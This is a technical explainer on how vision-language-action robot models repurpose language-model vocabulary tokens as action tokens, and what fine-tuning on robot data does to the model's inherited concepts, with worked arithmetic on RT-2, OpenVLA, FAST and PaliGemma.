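# What happens to a language model's concepts when robot actions take over its vocabulary tokens

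## How robot actions are written in a language model's vocabulary

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that controls a robot. It takes a camera image and a written instruction, such as "pick up the coffee cup", and outputs movements. Engineers usually start with a vision-language model (VLM), a network that has already learned from images and text on the web to answer questions about pictures, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. The robot can then draw on what the VLM learned, and may recognise objects that no robot recording contains. *OpenVLA* (2024), the paper on an openly released VLA of the same name, puts the largest robot datasets at 100,000 to a million examples. VLMs, by comparison, learn from billions of images and words.

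A VLM produces only text, so using one to control a robot requires a way to write movements as text. Since 2023, a common solution has been to take some entries of the model's vocabulary, often the rarest, and have the robot software decode each one as a small range of motion. These entries are called action tokens, and giving existing entries this new use is *token takeover*. Researchers disagree about what then happens to the concepts the model had already learned, partly because the training that gives a few hundred entries a new use also changes weights that the rest of the network depends on.

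Zhong, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models*, use "action token" broadly, for any intermediate output that leads to a movement, including a written plan or a picture of the goal. Token takeover involves action tokens in a narrower sense, as vocabulary entries that the software decodes as movement.

### Tokens, backbones and fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens rather than directly on letters or words. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into these tokens, each of which has an entry and an id number in a fixed vocabulary. *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (2024) describes the usual way to build that vocabulary, byte-pair encoding. It starts from a small set of basic symbols and repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighbours into a new symbol, adding one entry to the vocabulary each time. Common words end up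 as single tokens, while some entries hardly ever occur.

Inside the model each token has two vectors. The input row is the list of numbers the network receives when the token turns up in its input. The output row serves to score the token as a candidate for the next position: the network boils everything it has read down to a vector *h*, and the score of token *v* is the dot product of *h* with the output row *w_v*. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities,

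p(v) = exp(w_v · h) / Σ_u exp(w_u · h),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training by next-token prediction adjusts the network so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. To write a sentence, the model picks a token, appends it to the input and starts again. The many layers between the input rows and the output rows are shared weights, which process every kind of token.

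A VLM is a language model that can also take images as input. In the design that *OpenVLA* describes as standard, a visual encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, a small projector converts those vectors into the language model's input format, and the language model treats them much like additional tokens. When a VLM is part of a VLA, engineers call the whole VLM the backbone.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train such a network on new and usually narrower data. Full fine-tuning may change every weight. LoRA instead freezes each original weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it, so the layer computes with *W + BA*. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and thin matrices 32 wide, LoRA trains about 1.6% as many numbers as full fine-tuning. Training on new data can cause a network to lose earlier abilities, which is called catastrophic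 forgetting. Co-training mixes image-and-text data into the robot data to guard against this loss.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, which are the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. The network stays fixed during this training. If the probe can predict from the activations whether the input picture contains a knife, that information is present at that point in the network, even if the output doesn't depend on it.

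### RT-2: eight integers per step

Most later work either copies or reacts to a method from Google DeepMind. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) trained two existing VLMs, PaLI-X and PaLM-E, to output robot commands in the same stream as text. Each command covers one time step of a robot arm and has eight parts: a flag that ends the episode, three displacements of the hand (along x, y and z), three rotations, and the extension of the gripper. The flag is already discrete, but the other seven values are continuous, so the encoding divides each one's range into 256 equal bins and replaces the value with its bin number. If a displacement could range from 10 cm backward to 10 cm forward, each bin would be about 0.8 mm wide.

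Each time step thus becomes eight integers separated by spaces, although the paper's example, "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", has only seven. In training, the model receives the camera image and a prompt that asks what action the robot should take to carry out the instruction, and it learns to answer with the string of integers through next-token prediction. Much of the scheme's appeal was that the network needs no new layers or parameters.

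RT-2 needs 256 tokens to represent the bin numbers, and its two backbones supply them differently. PaLI-X has a separate token for every integer up to 1,000, so Brohan and colleagues used those: bin 128 is the token for the number 128. PaLM-E doesn't, so they overwrote its 256 least frequently used tokens. They class this as a form of symbol tuning, which is fine-tuning with arbitrary symbols in place of natural labels. An action token in PaLI-X therefore still serves as an ordinary numeral in captions, prices and dates, while one in PaLM-E was rarely used before. In both versions, the model has to use the context to determine whether to answer a question or move an arm, though on robot prompts the software also restricts its output to valid action tokens.

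Brohan and colleagues co-trained RT-2, mixing robot demonstrations with the VLM's original web data in each training batch. The demonstrations came from 13 robots operating in an office kitchen over 17 months. RT-2's best-known successor was not co-trained in this way.

### OpenVLA and the end of the Llama vocabulary

OpenVLA applies the same idea to a smaller, open model, the 7-billion-parameter Prismatic VLM, whose language model is Llama 2. It fine-tunes this model on 970,000 robot episodes and changes the encoding in two ways.

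RT-2's bins cover the range from the smallest to the largest value in the data. A single violent jerk in one recording can therefore widen every bin, so that most ordinary movements fall into only a few of them. OpenVLA instead spaces its bins between the 1st and 99th percentiles of each dimension, so a few outliers don't determine how wide the bins are.

The other is about where the tokens come from. A tokenizer often keeps some spare entries for later users, which would have been the natural place for actions, but Llama's has only 100 and the scheme needs 256. *OpenVLA* again opts for simplicity and overwrites the 256 least used tokens, which are the last 256 in Llama's vocabulary. The first *MolmoAct* (2025), a VLA from the Allen Institute for AI, does the same with the last 256 entries of Qwen2's vocabulary and lists them. Decoded into characters, they include rare Korean syllables, a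 phonetic letter and capitals from a mathematical typewriter alphabet.

The encoding "overwrites" a token only by assigning a second meaning to its id. The token's input and output rows start fine-tuning with their pretrained values, and training changes them from there. OpenVLA trains for 27 passes through its dataset, until the model predicts more than 95% of action tokens correctly, whereas language models usually train for one or two passes. The training loss counts only action tokens, so no example rewards the model for predicting a word correctly.

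### One movement, there and back

PyTorch's *VocabTailActionTokenizer*, a documentation page for a reimplementation of OpenVLA's encoding, makes the arithmetic explicit. It first rescales each movement so that the 1st percentile becomes −1 and the 99th becomes +1. Then it finds the bin number and subtracts it from the size of the vocabulary, which for Llama 2 is 32,000:

token id = 32000 − bin number.

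| Rescaled movement | Bin number | Token id | Value after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1 | 31999 | −0.9961 |
| 0.0 | 128 | 31872 | 0.0000 |
| 1.0 | 256 | 31744 | 0.9961 |

The largest backward movement uses the last entry in the vocabulary, and token ids decrease as the movement value rises from −1 to +1. Decoding returns the centre of a bin, so it does not return exactly −1 or +1.

The "256 bins" are really 256 edges, evenly spaced from −1 to +1, so there are only 255 intervals between them. Each interval is 2/255 wide, which puts the first centre at −1 + 1/255, or −0.9961, and the last at +0.9961. A movement of exactly +1.0 falls on the last edge, with no interval above it. It still gets the number 256, which the decoder maps to the last centre, the same one it uses for 255. Tokens 31744 and 31745 therefore produce the same motion.

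To get from the rescaled value *a* to a physical movement, the software runs the percentile formula:

movement = 0.5 × (a + 1) × (q99 − q01 + 0.00000001) + q01,

where q01 and q99 are the two percentiles and the tiny constant prevents a division by zero when the formula runs the other way. Take an invented arm whose forward displacement per step has a 1st percentile of −20 mm and a 99th of +30 mm. A demonstrator moves it 12 mm forward. Rescaled, that is 2 × (12 + 20)/50 − 1 = 0.28, which falls in bin 164, so the training target is token 31836. When the trained model later produces 31836, the decoder looks up the centre of bin 164, about 0.2824, and computes 0.5 × 1.2824 × 50 − 20, or 12.06 mm. The rounding error is never more than about a tenth of a millimetre within the range.

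On the same arm, token 31872, the one for zero, means 5 mm forward, because zero stands for the middle of the range and not for "stand still". Token 31836 is a rotation if it comes fourth in the string instead of first. Another robot's dataset has different percentiles, so the same token moves that robot a different distance. An action token therefore has no fixed physical meaning for the network to learn. Its meaning depends on its id, its position in the string and a table of statistics that the network is never given.

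### FAST: compressing a second of motion

Binning uses one token for each dimension at every timestep, which works for robots that receive few commands a second. A two-armed robot with 14 dimensions and 50 commands a second needs 700 tokens for one second of motion, and most of them are almost the same as the token for that dimension one timestep earlier. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues showed in *FAST* (2025) why this is bad for training. They trained a small model to predict a smooth curve through four given points, and increased the number of samples along the curve from 25 to 800. With binning, the error rose steeply as the sampling became finer, until the model merely copied the first value. Each new token carried so little information that the model could reach a low loss by copying.

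FAST, which comes from the robotics company Physical Intelligence and two universities, compresses the motion before the model has to learn it, in much the way that JPEG compresses a photograph:

1. Take a chunk of motion, usually one second, and rescale each dimension by its 1st and 99th percentiles, as OpenVLA does.
2. Apply the discrete cosine transform to each dimension. It rewrites the *H* successive values a_0, …, a_{H−1} as a sum of cosine waves, with coefficients (up to a scale factor) C_k = Σ_h a_h cos(πk(h + ½)/H). Low *k* gives the broad shape of the movement and high *k* the sudden jumps.
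3. Multiply the coefficients by 10 and round them to integers. Smooth motion has little high-frequency content, so most of them become zero. If a dimension holds one value for 50 steps, a single nonzero number remains.
4. String the integers of all dimensions together, lowest frequencies first.
5. Run byte-pair encoding over the string, as if the integers were letters, so that frequent combinations and long runs of zeros shrink to single tokens.

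Every step except the rounding is exactly reversible. FAST cuts the shirt-folding robot's 700 tokens a second to 53 on average. For a single arm at 5 commands a second, the reduction is modest, from 35 to 20. In the team's tests on table clearing (20 commands a second) and shirt folding (50 commands a second), policies learned the tasks with FAST but made no progress with plain binning.

Binning performs better than its reputation suggests when robots receive commands at a low rate. In *TOAST*, Shirai, Motoda and colleagues (October 2026) trained the same backbone with several tokenizers on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that runs at 10 commands a second. With all the training data, binning succeeded in 89.5% of trials, compared with 85.7% for the public FAST tokenizer and 92.4% for a FAST tokenizer they rebuilt with a smaller vocabulary.

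A FAST token is even harder to describe as a movement than an OpenVLA bin. It stands for a run of frequency coefficients, possibly from several joints, and the joints and frequencies they belong to depend on all the tokens before it. Shirai and colleagues point out that several token sequences can correctly encode the same motion, and FAST always picks one of them. Tokens from newer tokenizers are harder still to describe as movements. *ActionPiece* (2026) surveys a family of these tokenizers in which a neural network learns its own codebook of motion fragments instead of using fixed cosine waves.

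### Where FAST's tokens land in PaliGemma

Byte-pair encoding gives FAST its own vocabulary, which had 1,024 entries in most of the original experiments and, according to Shirai and colleagues, has 2,048 in the public version. Each entry still needs a token id in the VLM. Pertsch and colleagues write that they overwrite the VLM's least used tokens, following RT-2 and OpenVLA. That description is misleading for PaliGemma, the small Google VLM they used as their main backbone.

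The rule is in openpi, Physical Intelligence's public code, of which Hugging Face's *pi0 / src /openpi /models /tokenizer.py* is a copy. FAST token *t* gets the id

vocabulary size − 1 − 128 − t.

The 128 skips the last 128 entries, which a comment in the code identifies as special tokens. PaliGemma's vocabulary has 257,152 entries, according to the code of OpenTau, an open toolkit for training VLAs. FAST token 0 therefore gets id 257023, token 1023 gets 256000, and token 2047 gets 254976.

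Those ids were already in use. *PaliGemma* (2024) describes adding 1,024 location tokens and 128 tokens for outlining objects to the vocabulary of Gemma, its underlying language model. Image coordinates are divided into 1,024 steps, with one location token for each, and PaliGemma uses these tokens to mark where objects are. OpenTau lists their ids as 256000 to 257023.

| Ids in PaliGemma | What PaliGemma uses them for | What FAST puts there |
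|---|---|---|
| 254976–255999 | last 1,024 entries of Gemma's own vocabulary | tokens 2047 down to 1024 |
| 256000–257023 | 1,024 image locations | tokens 1023 down to 0 |
| 257024–257151 | 128 object-outline codes | nothing (skipped) |

So the first 1,024 FAST tokens fall exactly on the location tokens, in reverse order. For instance, FAST token 978 gets id 256045, which in PaliGemma is location 45, a point about 4% of the way along one side of the picture. Location tokens are rare in ordinary prose, so "least used" is fair in that sense. But PaliGemma was trained to use them to detect objects and to find the thing a phrase refers to, and a robot could well use that ability. A study of a FAST model on PaliGemma is therefore not a test of replacing empty tokens. The larger public tokenizer also takes over the end of Gemma's text vocabulary, where the tokens are closer to rare leftovers.

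### The options, and who uses them now

Takeover of rare entries is one of six ways to get movements out of a VLM.

- *Number tokens.* The bin number is written with the model's existing token for that integer, as in the PaLI-X version of RT-2. This requires a vocabulary with a single token for each integer.
- *Rare tokens.* RT-2 on PaLM-E, OpenVLA, the first MolmoAct of August 2025 and the original FAST models all take over the end of the vocabulary or its least used part. The approach lives on in research code: Shirai and colleagues built their 2026 comparison on openpi.
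- *Reserved unused tokens.* Some newer vocabularies have thousands of spare entries. Gemma 3 is one, and *Actions as Language* (2025) tested a variant that writes the ten digits with ten of its unused entries, ids 262035 to 262044. The paper's main method is plain text, and the variant served as a comparison.
- *Newly added tokens.* The vocabulary grows, and the new entries get fresh input and output rows. *LLaDA-VLA* (2025) adds one token per bin and spends seven on each time step. *RoboAlign* (2026) adds about 2,000 for FAST. Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoAct2*, work with 2,048 action tokens in the FAST style and 256 tokens for the robot's current posture, and train the embeddings of the added tokens along with the rest of the model.
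- *Plain text.* The model writes the movement in ordinary characters and its vocabulary stays as it was. Goyal, Hadfield and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-0*, do this at NVIDIA. *TokenPB* (2026) compresses the motion with FAST first and then spells out the result in numerals.
- *An action expert.* A separate module puts out continuous movements, and the robot needs no action tokens to run.

*Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025) describes the winning entry in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which gave its 1,024 FAST tokens their own embedding table and output layer, entirely outside the language vocabulary. This was workable because its builders had also removed text input. Adding new tokens, unlike taking over existing ones, requires choosing starting values for their embedding rows. PaliGemma's developers tried two methods for their location and outline tokens. Starting each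 new row at the average of the old ones gave better predictions at first, but the gain vanished within a thousand training steps. Small random values gave the better model in the end, including on a task that relies heavily on the new tokens. The starting values can evidently matter even after long training, at least in a model that learns images and text.

By late 2026 the action expert has become the usual choice for the final output. *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) describes tokens in the language stream as the approach of early VLAs and continuous generators as that of more recent ones. Most such experts work by flow matching. In the version of Fang and colleagues, training takes a real chunk of motion *a*, mixes it with random noise *ε* in proportion to a number *t* between 0 and 1,

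x_t = (1 − t)ε + t·a,

and teaches the expert to predict the direction from noise to motion, a − ε, given the mixture and what the backbone has computed about the scene. To act, the expert starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions in small steps until a smooth movement remains.

Speed is one reason for the change. Pertsch and colleagues measured about 750 milliseconds for a FAST model to produce one second of motion, because it has to run its full 2-billion-parameter language model for each of 30 to 60 tokens. A comparable model with a 300-million-parameter expert took 100 milliseconds. But the FAST model needed only a fifth of the computing time to train. Several current systems use both tokens and an expert.

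*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), from Physical Intelligence, describes a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 backbone that learns to predict FAST tokens, and an 860-million-parameter expert that produces the movements and can use all the backbone's activations. Training signals from the expert do not flow back into the backbone. *π\*0.6* (2025), from the same company, describes the same arrangement and adds that the expert never receives the tokenized action as input, so it cannot copy the answer. MolmoAct2 and *LabVLA* (2026), a model for laboratory work, are trained in stages. The VLM first trains on FAST-style tokens alone, and the expert is added later. According to *LabVLA*, an expert attached directly to an ordinary VLM trains unstably because the VLM has not yet been trained on actions.

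A robot of this kind may never emit an action token while it works, but its backbone has still learned to predict action tokens, using the same weights that encode concepts such as cups and knives.

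## What training on action tokens changes inside the network

Fine-tuning a VLM on robot movements changes two sets of weights. The first is the input and output embeddings of the few hundred vocabulary tokens reused for actions. The second is the shared weights, which process every word and picture. The gradient of the training loss explains why the two changes differ so much in size and reach.

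### How one prediction moves the weights

A gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Training moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction. In next-token prediction the loss is the cross-entropy, L = −log p_y, where *y* is the token that really came next. With *h* as before and *w_k* as the output row of token *k*, the score is z_k = w_k · h. Putting the formula for the probabilities into the loss gives

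L = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j).

The derivative with respect to a single score is

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − 1[k = y],

where 1[k = y] equals 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Each score is the product of a row and *h*, so the chain rule yields one gradient for the rows and one for *h*:

∂L/∂w_k = (p_k − 1[k = y]) h

∂L/∂h = Σ_k p_k w_k − w_y.

By the first formula, the correct token's row moves towards *h*, and every other row moves away from *h* in proportion to the probability the model gave its token. The correct token on robot prompts is an action token, so the model soon learns to give ordinary words almost no probability, and their output rows almost stop moving.

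The gradient on *h*, by contrast, is the difference between the probability-weighted average of the output rows and the correct row. It vanishes only when the model is nearly certain of the right answer. If the model splits its probability between two action bins, the gradient on *h* is still large, even when every ordinary word has almost no probability.

*h* itself is not a weight. It is the result of all the layers below, and the training procedure passes the push down to them. In the simplest case, a single layer computes h = Wx from its input activations *x*. Writing *g* for the gradient on *h*, the gradient on *W* is g xᵀ, so a step of size η changes the layer's response to some other input *x′* by

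−η g (x · x′).

The change depends on how much the activations from the two inputs overlap. If a caption prompt and a robot prompt produce similar activations because both show a cup, training on the arm movement also changes how the layer handles the caption. If their activations don't overlap, the caption is unaffected. Real networks have many layers with nonlinear steps in between, but each weight matrix still gets a gradient of this form. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) found action tokens represented in every layer of the VLAs it examined, most of all in the last.

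### A vocabulary of three tokens

A toy model in which *h* has only two numbers shows the difference. Its vocabulary has the word "cup", with output row (1, 0), and two action tokens, A with row (0, 1) and B with row (0, −1). The first coordinate of *h* therefore separates the word from the actions, and the second separates the two actions. The correct answer is A. The table gives the gradients for two values of *h*, one from early in fine-tuning, when "cup" is still the most likely output, and one from later. For simplicity, the output rows are the same in both cases.

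| | Early: h = (2, 0) | Later: h = (−6, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "cup" | 0.787 | 0.001 |
| Probability of A and of B | 0.107 each | 0.499 each |
| Gradient on the row of "cup" | (1.57, 0) | (−0.007, 0) |
| Gradient on the row of A | (−1.79, 0) | (3.00, 0) |
| Gradient on the row of B | (0.21, 0) | (−3.00, 0) |
| Gradient on *h* | (0.79, −1.00) | (0.001, −1.00) |

The gradient on the row for "cup" shrinks about 200-fold between the two columns. The second coordinate of the gradient on *h* stays at −1.00 because the model still doesn't distinguish the correct movement from the others. The layers below therefore keep changing at full strength to learn which movement to predict, a task unrelated to words.

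Fine-tuning can change how the model uses a word even if the word's row stays the same. When someone asks the fine-tuned model what is in a picture, the score for "cup" is still w_cup · h, but *h* now comes from layers that fine-tuning has altered.

The new rows can also disturb text even when the shared weights don't change. Suppose training takes one step of size 0.1 from the early state and changes only the rows. For a question about a picture that produces the same *h* = (2, 0), the probability of "cup" falls from 79% to 69%, while that of action token A rises from 11% to 18%. An engineer who saved the old rows can easily repair this damage by pasting them back, but that would not restore the shared weights.

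Some policies avoid the competition between words and movements. PyTorch's documentation describes a convention in which the policy chooses only among the 256 bins. The loss then excludes words, so their output rows get no gradient, but the gradient on *h* has the same form as before.

Word rows can still move despite their minute gradients, because large models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. A minute gradient that keeps pointing the same way can therefore add up to a real change. On robot prompts every ordinary word is a wrong answer, so training pushes all their rows away from the same *h*. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes this drift in ordinary language training, where it affects tokens that are never the right answer. Ordinary words become such tokens in robot fine-tuning without text.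 The drift is fairly harmless to the extent that the rows share it, because if every word's score falls by the same amount, the words keep their probabilities relative to one another.

### How small the taken rows are

Each token in Llama 2 7B has a row of 4,096 numbers in the input matrix and another in the output matrix. The 256 tokens that OpenVLA takes over therefore account for 2 × 256 × 4,096, or about 2.1 million, parameters, which is 0.03% of the model. Full fine-tuning can also change all the other parameters.

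*OpenVLA* gives some idea of which parts of the network need to change for robot control. It adapted a version of the model already trained on the large robot dataset to a new table-mounted arm, unfreezing different parts each time, and tested each variant in 33 trials.

| Parts that training could change | Parameters trained (millions) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 7,188 | 69.7% |
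| Token rows and last layer | 465 | 30.3% |
| Everything except the vision encoder | 6,760 | 47.0% |
| Vision encoder, token rows and last layer | 914 | 62.1% |
| Small LoRA matrices on all linear layers | 98 | 68.2% |

Training only the token rows and the last layer gave less than half the success rate of full fine-tuning, even though it trained every row in the vocabulary, not just 256. Much of the shortfall came from freezing the vision encoder. When the vision encoder was also trained, success rose to 62.1%, with nearly all the language model's layers still frozen. The standard errors are six to eight percentage points, so this result is hard to distinguish from full fine-tuning.

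The starting model in this experiment had been through full robot training, so its middle layers had already adapted to predicting movements. The results show only that moving to another arm required little further change in those layers, not that a VLM can learn to control a robot without changing them.

### When one row does two jobs

In Llama 2, a token's input row and output row are separate vectors. The Gemma models use one vector for both, which is called weight tying. Land and Bartolo list the original Gemma as tied and Llama 2 as untied, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Gemma 3 as tied. Weight tying matters for token takeover because PaliGemma, the usual backbone for FAST, is built on Gemma.

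In an untied model, an input row gets a gradient only when its token appears in the input. Robot instructions contain words such as "pick" and "cup", so the input rows for those words can change. If no instruction mentions a mortgage, the input row for "mortgage" gets no gradient and changes only if the optimiser applies weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights towards zero. Action tokens appear in the input because the model takes each one as input before generating the next, so their input rows also get gradients.

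In a tied model, each token uses the same row for input and output, so that row gets the sum of the input and output gradients. The output gradient reaches every row at every step, including the row for "mortgage", so it also changes that word's input embedding. The effect is small for words, for the reasons given above, but large for action tokens, whose input embeddings depend heavily on the updates that trained the model to output them.

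*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) measured this imbalance in language models by comparing tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, an open model. After the best linear alignment between the sets of vectors, the tied rows had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied model's output rows, against 0.53 with its input rows. In the untied version, the output rows also moved much further during training. After 20,000 steps, their similarity to their starting values was about 0.56, compared with 0.87 for the input rows. Scaling up the input gradients in a tied model reduced the bias, which supports the paper's explanation that output gradients dominate.

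All these runs started from random weights, where predictions are poor and output gradients are large. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model, so the figures don't transfer directly. But training on an action token resembles the start of training, because the model has rarely predicted the token before and now it is often the right answer. In PaliGemma, the update that trains the model to predict an old location token as a piece of motion therefore also changes how the model would read that location in a prompt.

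### What the taken tokens used to mean

Some vocabularies contain entries with no meaning to lose, as the expression "least used tokens" suggests. By 2023, users had found that typing certain strings, notably "SolidGoldMagikarp", made language models behave erratically. The tokenizer had an entry for this string, but the string appeared rarely or never in the model's training data.

Land and Bartolo built an automatic search for these under-trained tokens. In untied models they looked for unusually short input rows, since the row for a token that never appears in training keeps its small starting values or shrinks under weight decay. In tied models they looked for rows close to the average of the rows for tokens known to be unused. They then prompted the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens, and counted a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability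 of at least 1%.

In Gemma 2B, 3,161 of the 5,117 candidates failed the test, but in Llama 2 7B only 20 of 639 did, mostly long non-English words such as "Mediabestanden", Dutch for "media files". OpenVLA takes over 256 entries, so at least 236 of them were not confirmed as under-trained. The test is deliberately strict about what counts as under-trained, so a token can pass even if the model learned little about it. Still, most of the entries that OpenVLA overwrites probably worked normally before.

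They appear to be mainly single characters from scripts that are rare in Llama's training text, such as Chinese characters and Korean syllables. The last entry, id 31999, appears to be 给, an everyday Chinese character for "give". *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (2023) reports that the original LLaMA vocabulary, which Llama 2 kept, has fewer than a thousand Chinese characters. The tokenizer splits any other Chinese character into three or four tokens that stand for single bytes. A character with its own entry is therefore likely to be one of the more common ones in Chinese, even though it is rare in Llama's mostly English training text.

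The takeover itself could thus have removed only some of OpenVLA's ability to read and write a couple of hundred characters. That would matter to a Chinese-speaking user, but it hardly affects what an English-language VLM has learned about cups, knives or fire, because the taken-over rows include neither the English words for these things nor the layers that process them. PaliGemma could lose more, since the first 1,024 FAST tokens replace working location codes.

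By contrast, the reserved entries in Gemma 3, which *Actions as Language* used for digits in one of its variants, never had a meaning. According to Land and Bartolo, training still moves the output rows of such tokens in a common direction that gives them strongly negative scores, so the model almost never produces them. The gradient formula suggests that training on actions would quickly overcome this, because when a token with a probability near zero becomes the correct answer, the gradient on its row is almost exactly −*h*, the largest that a given *h* can produce.

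Old embedding rows also serve as the starting point for new ones. In *MolmoAct: Action Reasoning Models that can Reason in Space*, Lee, Duan and colleagues (2025) object that tokens from the end of a vocabulary are unrelated to one another, while bins have an order, with bin 164 next to bin 165 and far from bin 20. The cross-entropy loss does not supply that order, because it penalises a near miss and a wild miss equally when the correct token has the same probability. They therefore assign similar characters to neighbouring bins, and they credit this with a substantial reduction in training time. Their figures, 9,216 GPU hours against 50,000 for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, compare two quite different systems and so provide little evidence of the effect of the assignment itself.

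### When an instruction contains an action token

Training a model to use a token for robot actions changes what the model does with that token, but the tokenizer still turns the same text into the same id. The Hugging Face *tokenizer config* for a fine-tuned OpenVLA specifies the ordinary Llama tokenizer plus a padding token at id 32000. These settings don't prevent the 256 action tokens from appearing in an instruction.

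Suppose a user types 把杯子给我, "give me the cup". If 给 is id 31999, the model receives the same input row that it reads after choosing the most negative value for some dimension of a movement. The software decodes only the tokens that the model outputs, so reading 给 won't directly make the robot jerk backward, but the model could misread the request. It might use the context to recognise the character as text, much as the PaLI-X version of RT-2 has to distinguish a price from a bin number. But RT-2 also trained on web data in which numbers kept their usual meaning, and OpenVLA's training had no such data.

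Users could be more likely to cause a collision in PaliGemma, because location codes are a natural way to point at something in an image and a user might well put one into an instruction. If the tokenizer accepts the code as a single token, a model trained with FAST would process it as a fragment of motion instead of a place. Land and Bartolo similarly warn about special tokens that people type as plain text, and advise developers to handle them carefully in both training data and user input.

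Nobody seems to have published a test of this collision. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) comes closest. It alters the instructions given to two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and traces the effects inside the modules that produce their movements. An easy direct test on OpenVLA would be to add a character whose token now stands for an action to one copy of an English instruction, add an equally rare character whose token was not reassigned to another copy, and compare the resulting movements.

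### How hard OpenVLA's training pushes on the shared weights

The gradient on *h* updated OpenVLA's shared weights over an unusually long training run. Training made 27 passes through the robot data in batches of 2,048 examples and took 14 days on 64 GPUs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, stayed at 0.00002 throughout, the same rate used to train Prismatic, the underlying VLM, on images and text. This rate gave the best results in tests that spanned several orders of magnitude.

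Prismatic had learned from about a million examples of text, with or without images, and OpenVLA's robot training included none of them. The robot examples include instructions, but only as input. If the model became worse at describing a picture, the loss on action tokens would not reflect this unless the robot's movements also got worse.

Training on action tokens changed the vision encoder as well as the language layers. Builders of VLMs often freeze the encoder because this tends to give better results and may protect what it learned from web images. *OpenVLA* reports that a robot policy instead needed the encoder to be fine-tuned, perhaps because the original missed the fine spatial detail that precise movement requires.

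This pressure should ease as predictions improve, since the gradient on *h* shrinks when the model becomes confident of the right token. It eased less on DROID, a large and varied robot dataset that made up a tenth of the mixture, because the model's predictions of action tokens there remained poor. The team removed DROID for the final third of training to protect the quality of the finished model.

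*OpenVLA* includes one comparison with a model that kept web data in its training, RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter successor to RT-2. OpenVLA did as well or better in most task categories, but RT-2-X did better on tasks with objects, instructions and concepts absent from the robot data. The paper attributes that lead to RT-2-X's larger web pretraining and its co-training on web and robot data. RT-2-X was also almost eight times as large, so the comparison doesn't show how much co-training contributed, and *OpenVLA* leaves open whether co-training would substantially improve a VLA.

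## Three views of what happens to inherited concepts

Training on robot movements changes weights that also process words and pictures. Researchers have three views of what then happens to the concepts those weights encode. On the *label view*, an action token is only a new name for an output, and the model still knows what it knew before. On the *erasure view*, training on robot data overwrites what the VLM had learned. On the *disconnection view*, the knowledge is still in the network but the policy can't use it, partly because action tokens aren't connected to the meanings of words. The researchers don't use these names, and several of them hold parts of more than one view.

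### The tokens are only labels

Brohan and colleagues likened their takeover of PaLM-E's rarest tokens to symbol tuning, which Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*. A symbol-tuning prompt gives a language model several labelled examples, such as reviews, with arbitrary labels such as "Foo" and "Bar" in place of "positive" and "negative". The prompt has no instructions, so the model must infer the labels' meanings from the examples. Wei and colleagues used 22 datasets and about 30,000 symbols, and picked new labels at random for each prompt.

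They tuned several sizes of Flan-PaLM, a text-only model, and tested them on eleven other datasets. The average accuracy of the 62-billion-parameter model rose from 50.5% to 60.3% on prompts without instructions or meaningful labels, and from 74.3% to 75.5% on prompts with both. The model had learned to work with arbitrary labels and was no worse with ordinary ones. This supports the label view. A model that can tell a good review from a bad one doesn't lose that ability by answering "Foo", and by the same reasoning a VLM that recognises a cup should still recognise it when the answer is a motion bin.

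The analogy with robot actions is loose, however. In symbol tuning, a label's meaning changes from prompt to prompt, and the model infers it from the examples. A robot prompt contains no examples, and the code stays the same throughout training, so the model has to store it in its weights. Robot control also requires more new learning. Flan-PaLM could already do much of the classification and mainly had to attach a symbol to the result, whereas an ordinary VLM has never learned which motor command brings a gripper to a cup. Brohan and colleagues write that earlier work had shown symbol tuning to work well for VLMs, but they cite Wei and colleagues, whose work involved no images.

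Symbol tuning also did some damage. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, lost 6.3 percentage points on prompts with instructions and meaningful labels. Wei and colleagues suggest that overfitting overrode its prior knowledge. Tuning on only one or two datasets also hurt performance on prompts with meaningful labels. OpenVLA resembles both cases because it has 7 billion parameters and was trained on a single kind of task. It was also trained for much longer. The 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM processed about 128,000 sequences during symbol tuning, fewer than OpenVLA processes in 63 batches.

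### What RT-2 did with web knowledge

RT-2's behaviour on robots is better evidence for the label view than the analogy is. Brohan and colleagues wrote 38 instructions that depend on knowledge absent from the robot data, and ran each one five times per model. Some involve symbols ("push coke can on top of heart"), some need reasoning ("move banana near the sum of two plus one"), and some require recognising a person, such as Taylor Swift in a photograph. The movements are familiar, such as picking up a can and putting it down somewhere else. RT-2 was compared with policies that included RT-1, its much smaller predecessor, and one built on the pretrained vision model VC-1. Both were trained on the same robot data but without a VLM.

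| Success rate (%) | VC-1 | RT-1 | RT-2 on PaLM-E (12B) | RT-2 on PaLI-X (55B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 11 | 16 | 36 | 82 |
| Reasoning | 10 | 16 | 43 | 46 |
| People | 13 | 20 | 43 | 53 |
| Average | 11 | 17 | 40 | 60 |

Both versions of RT-2 used web knowledge to choose where to move. The PaLM-E column is the most relevant here because only that version overwrote rare tokens. Its average is more than twice RT-1's, so a policy can still use at least some of its concepts when its action tokens are arbitrary.

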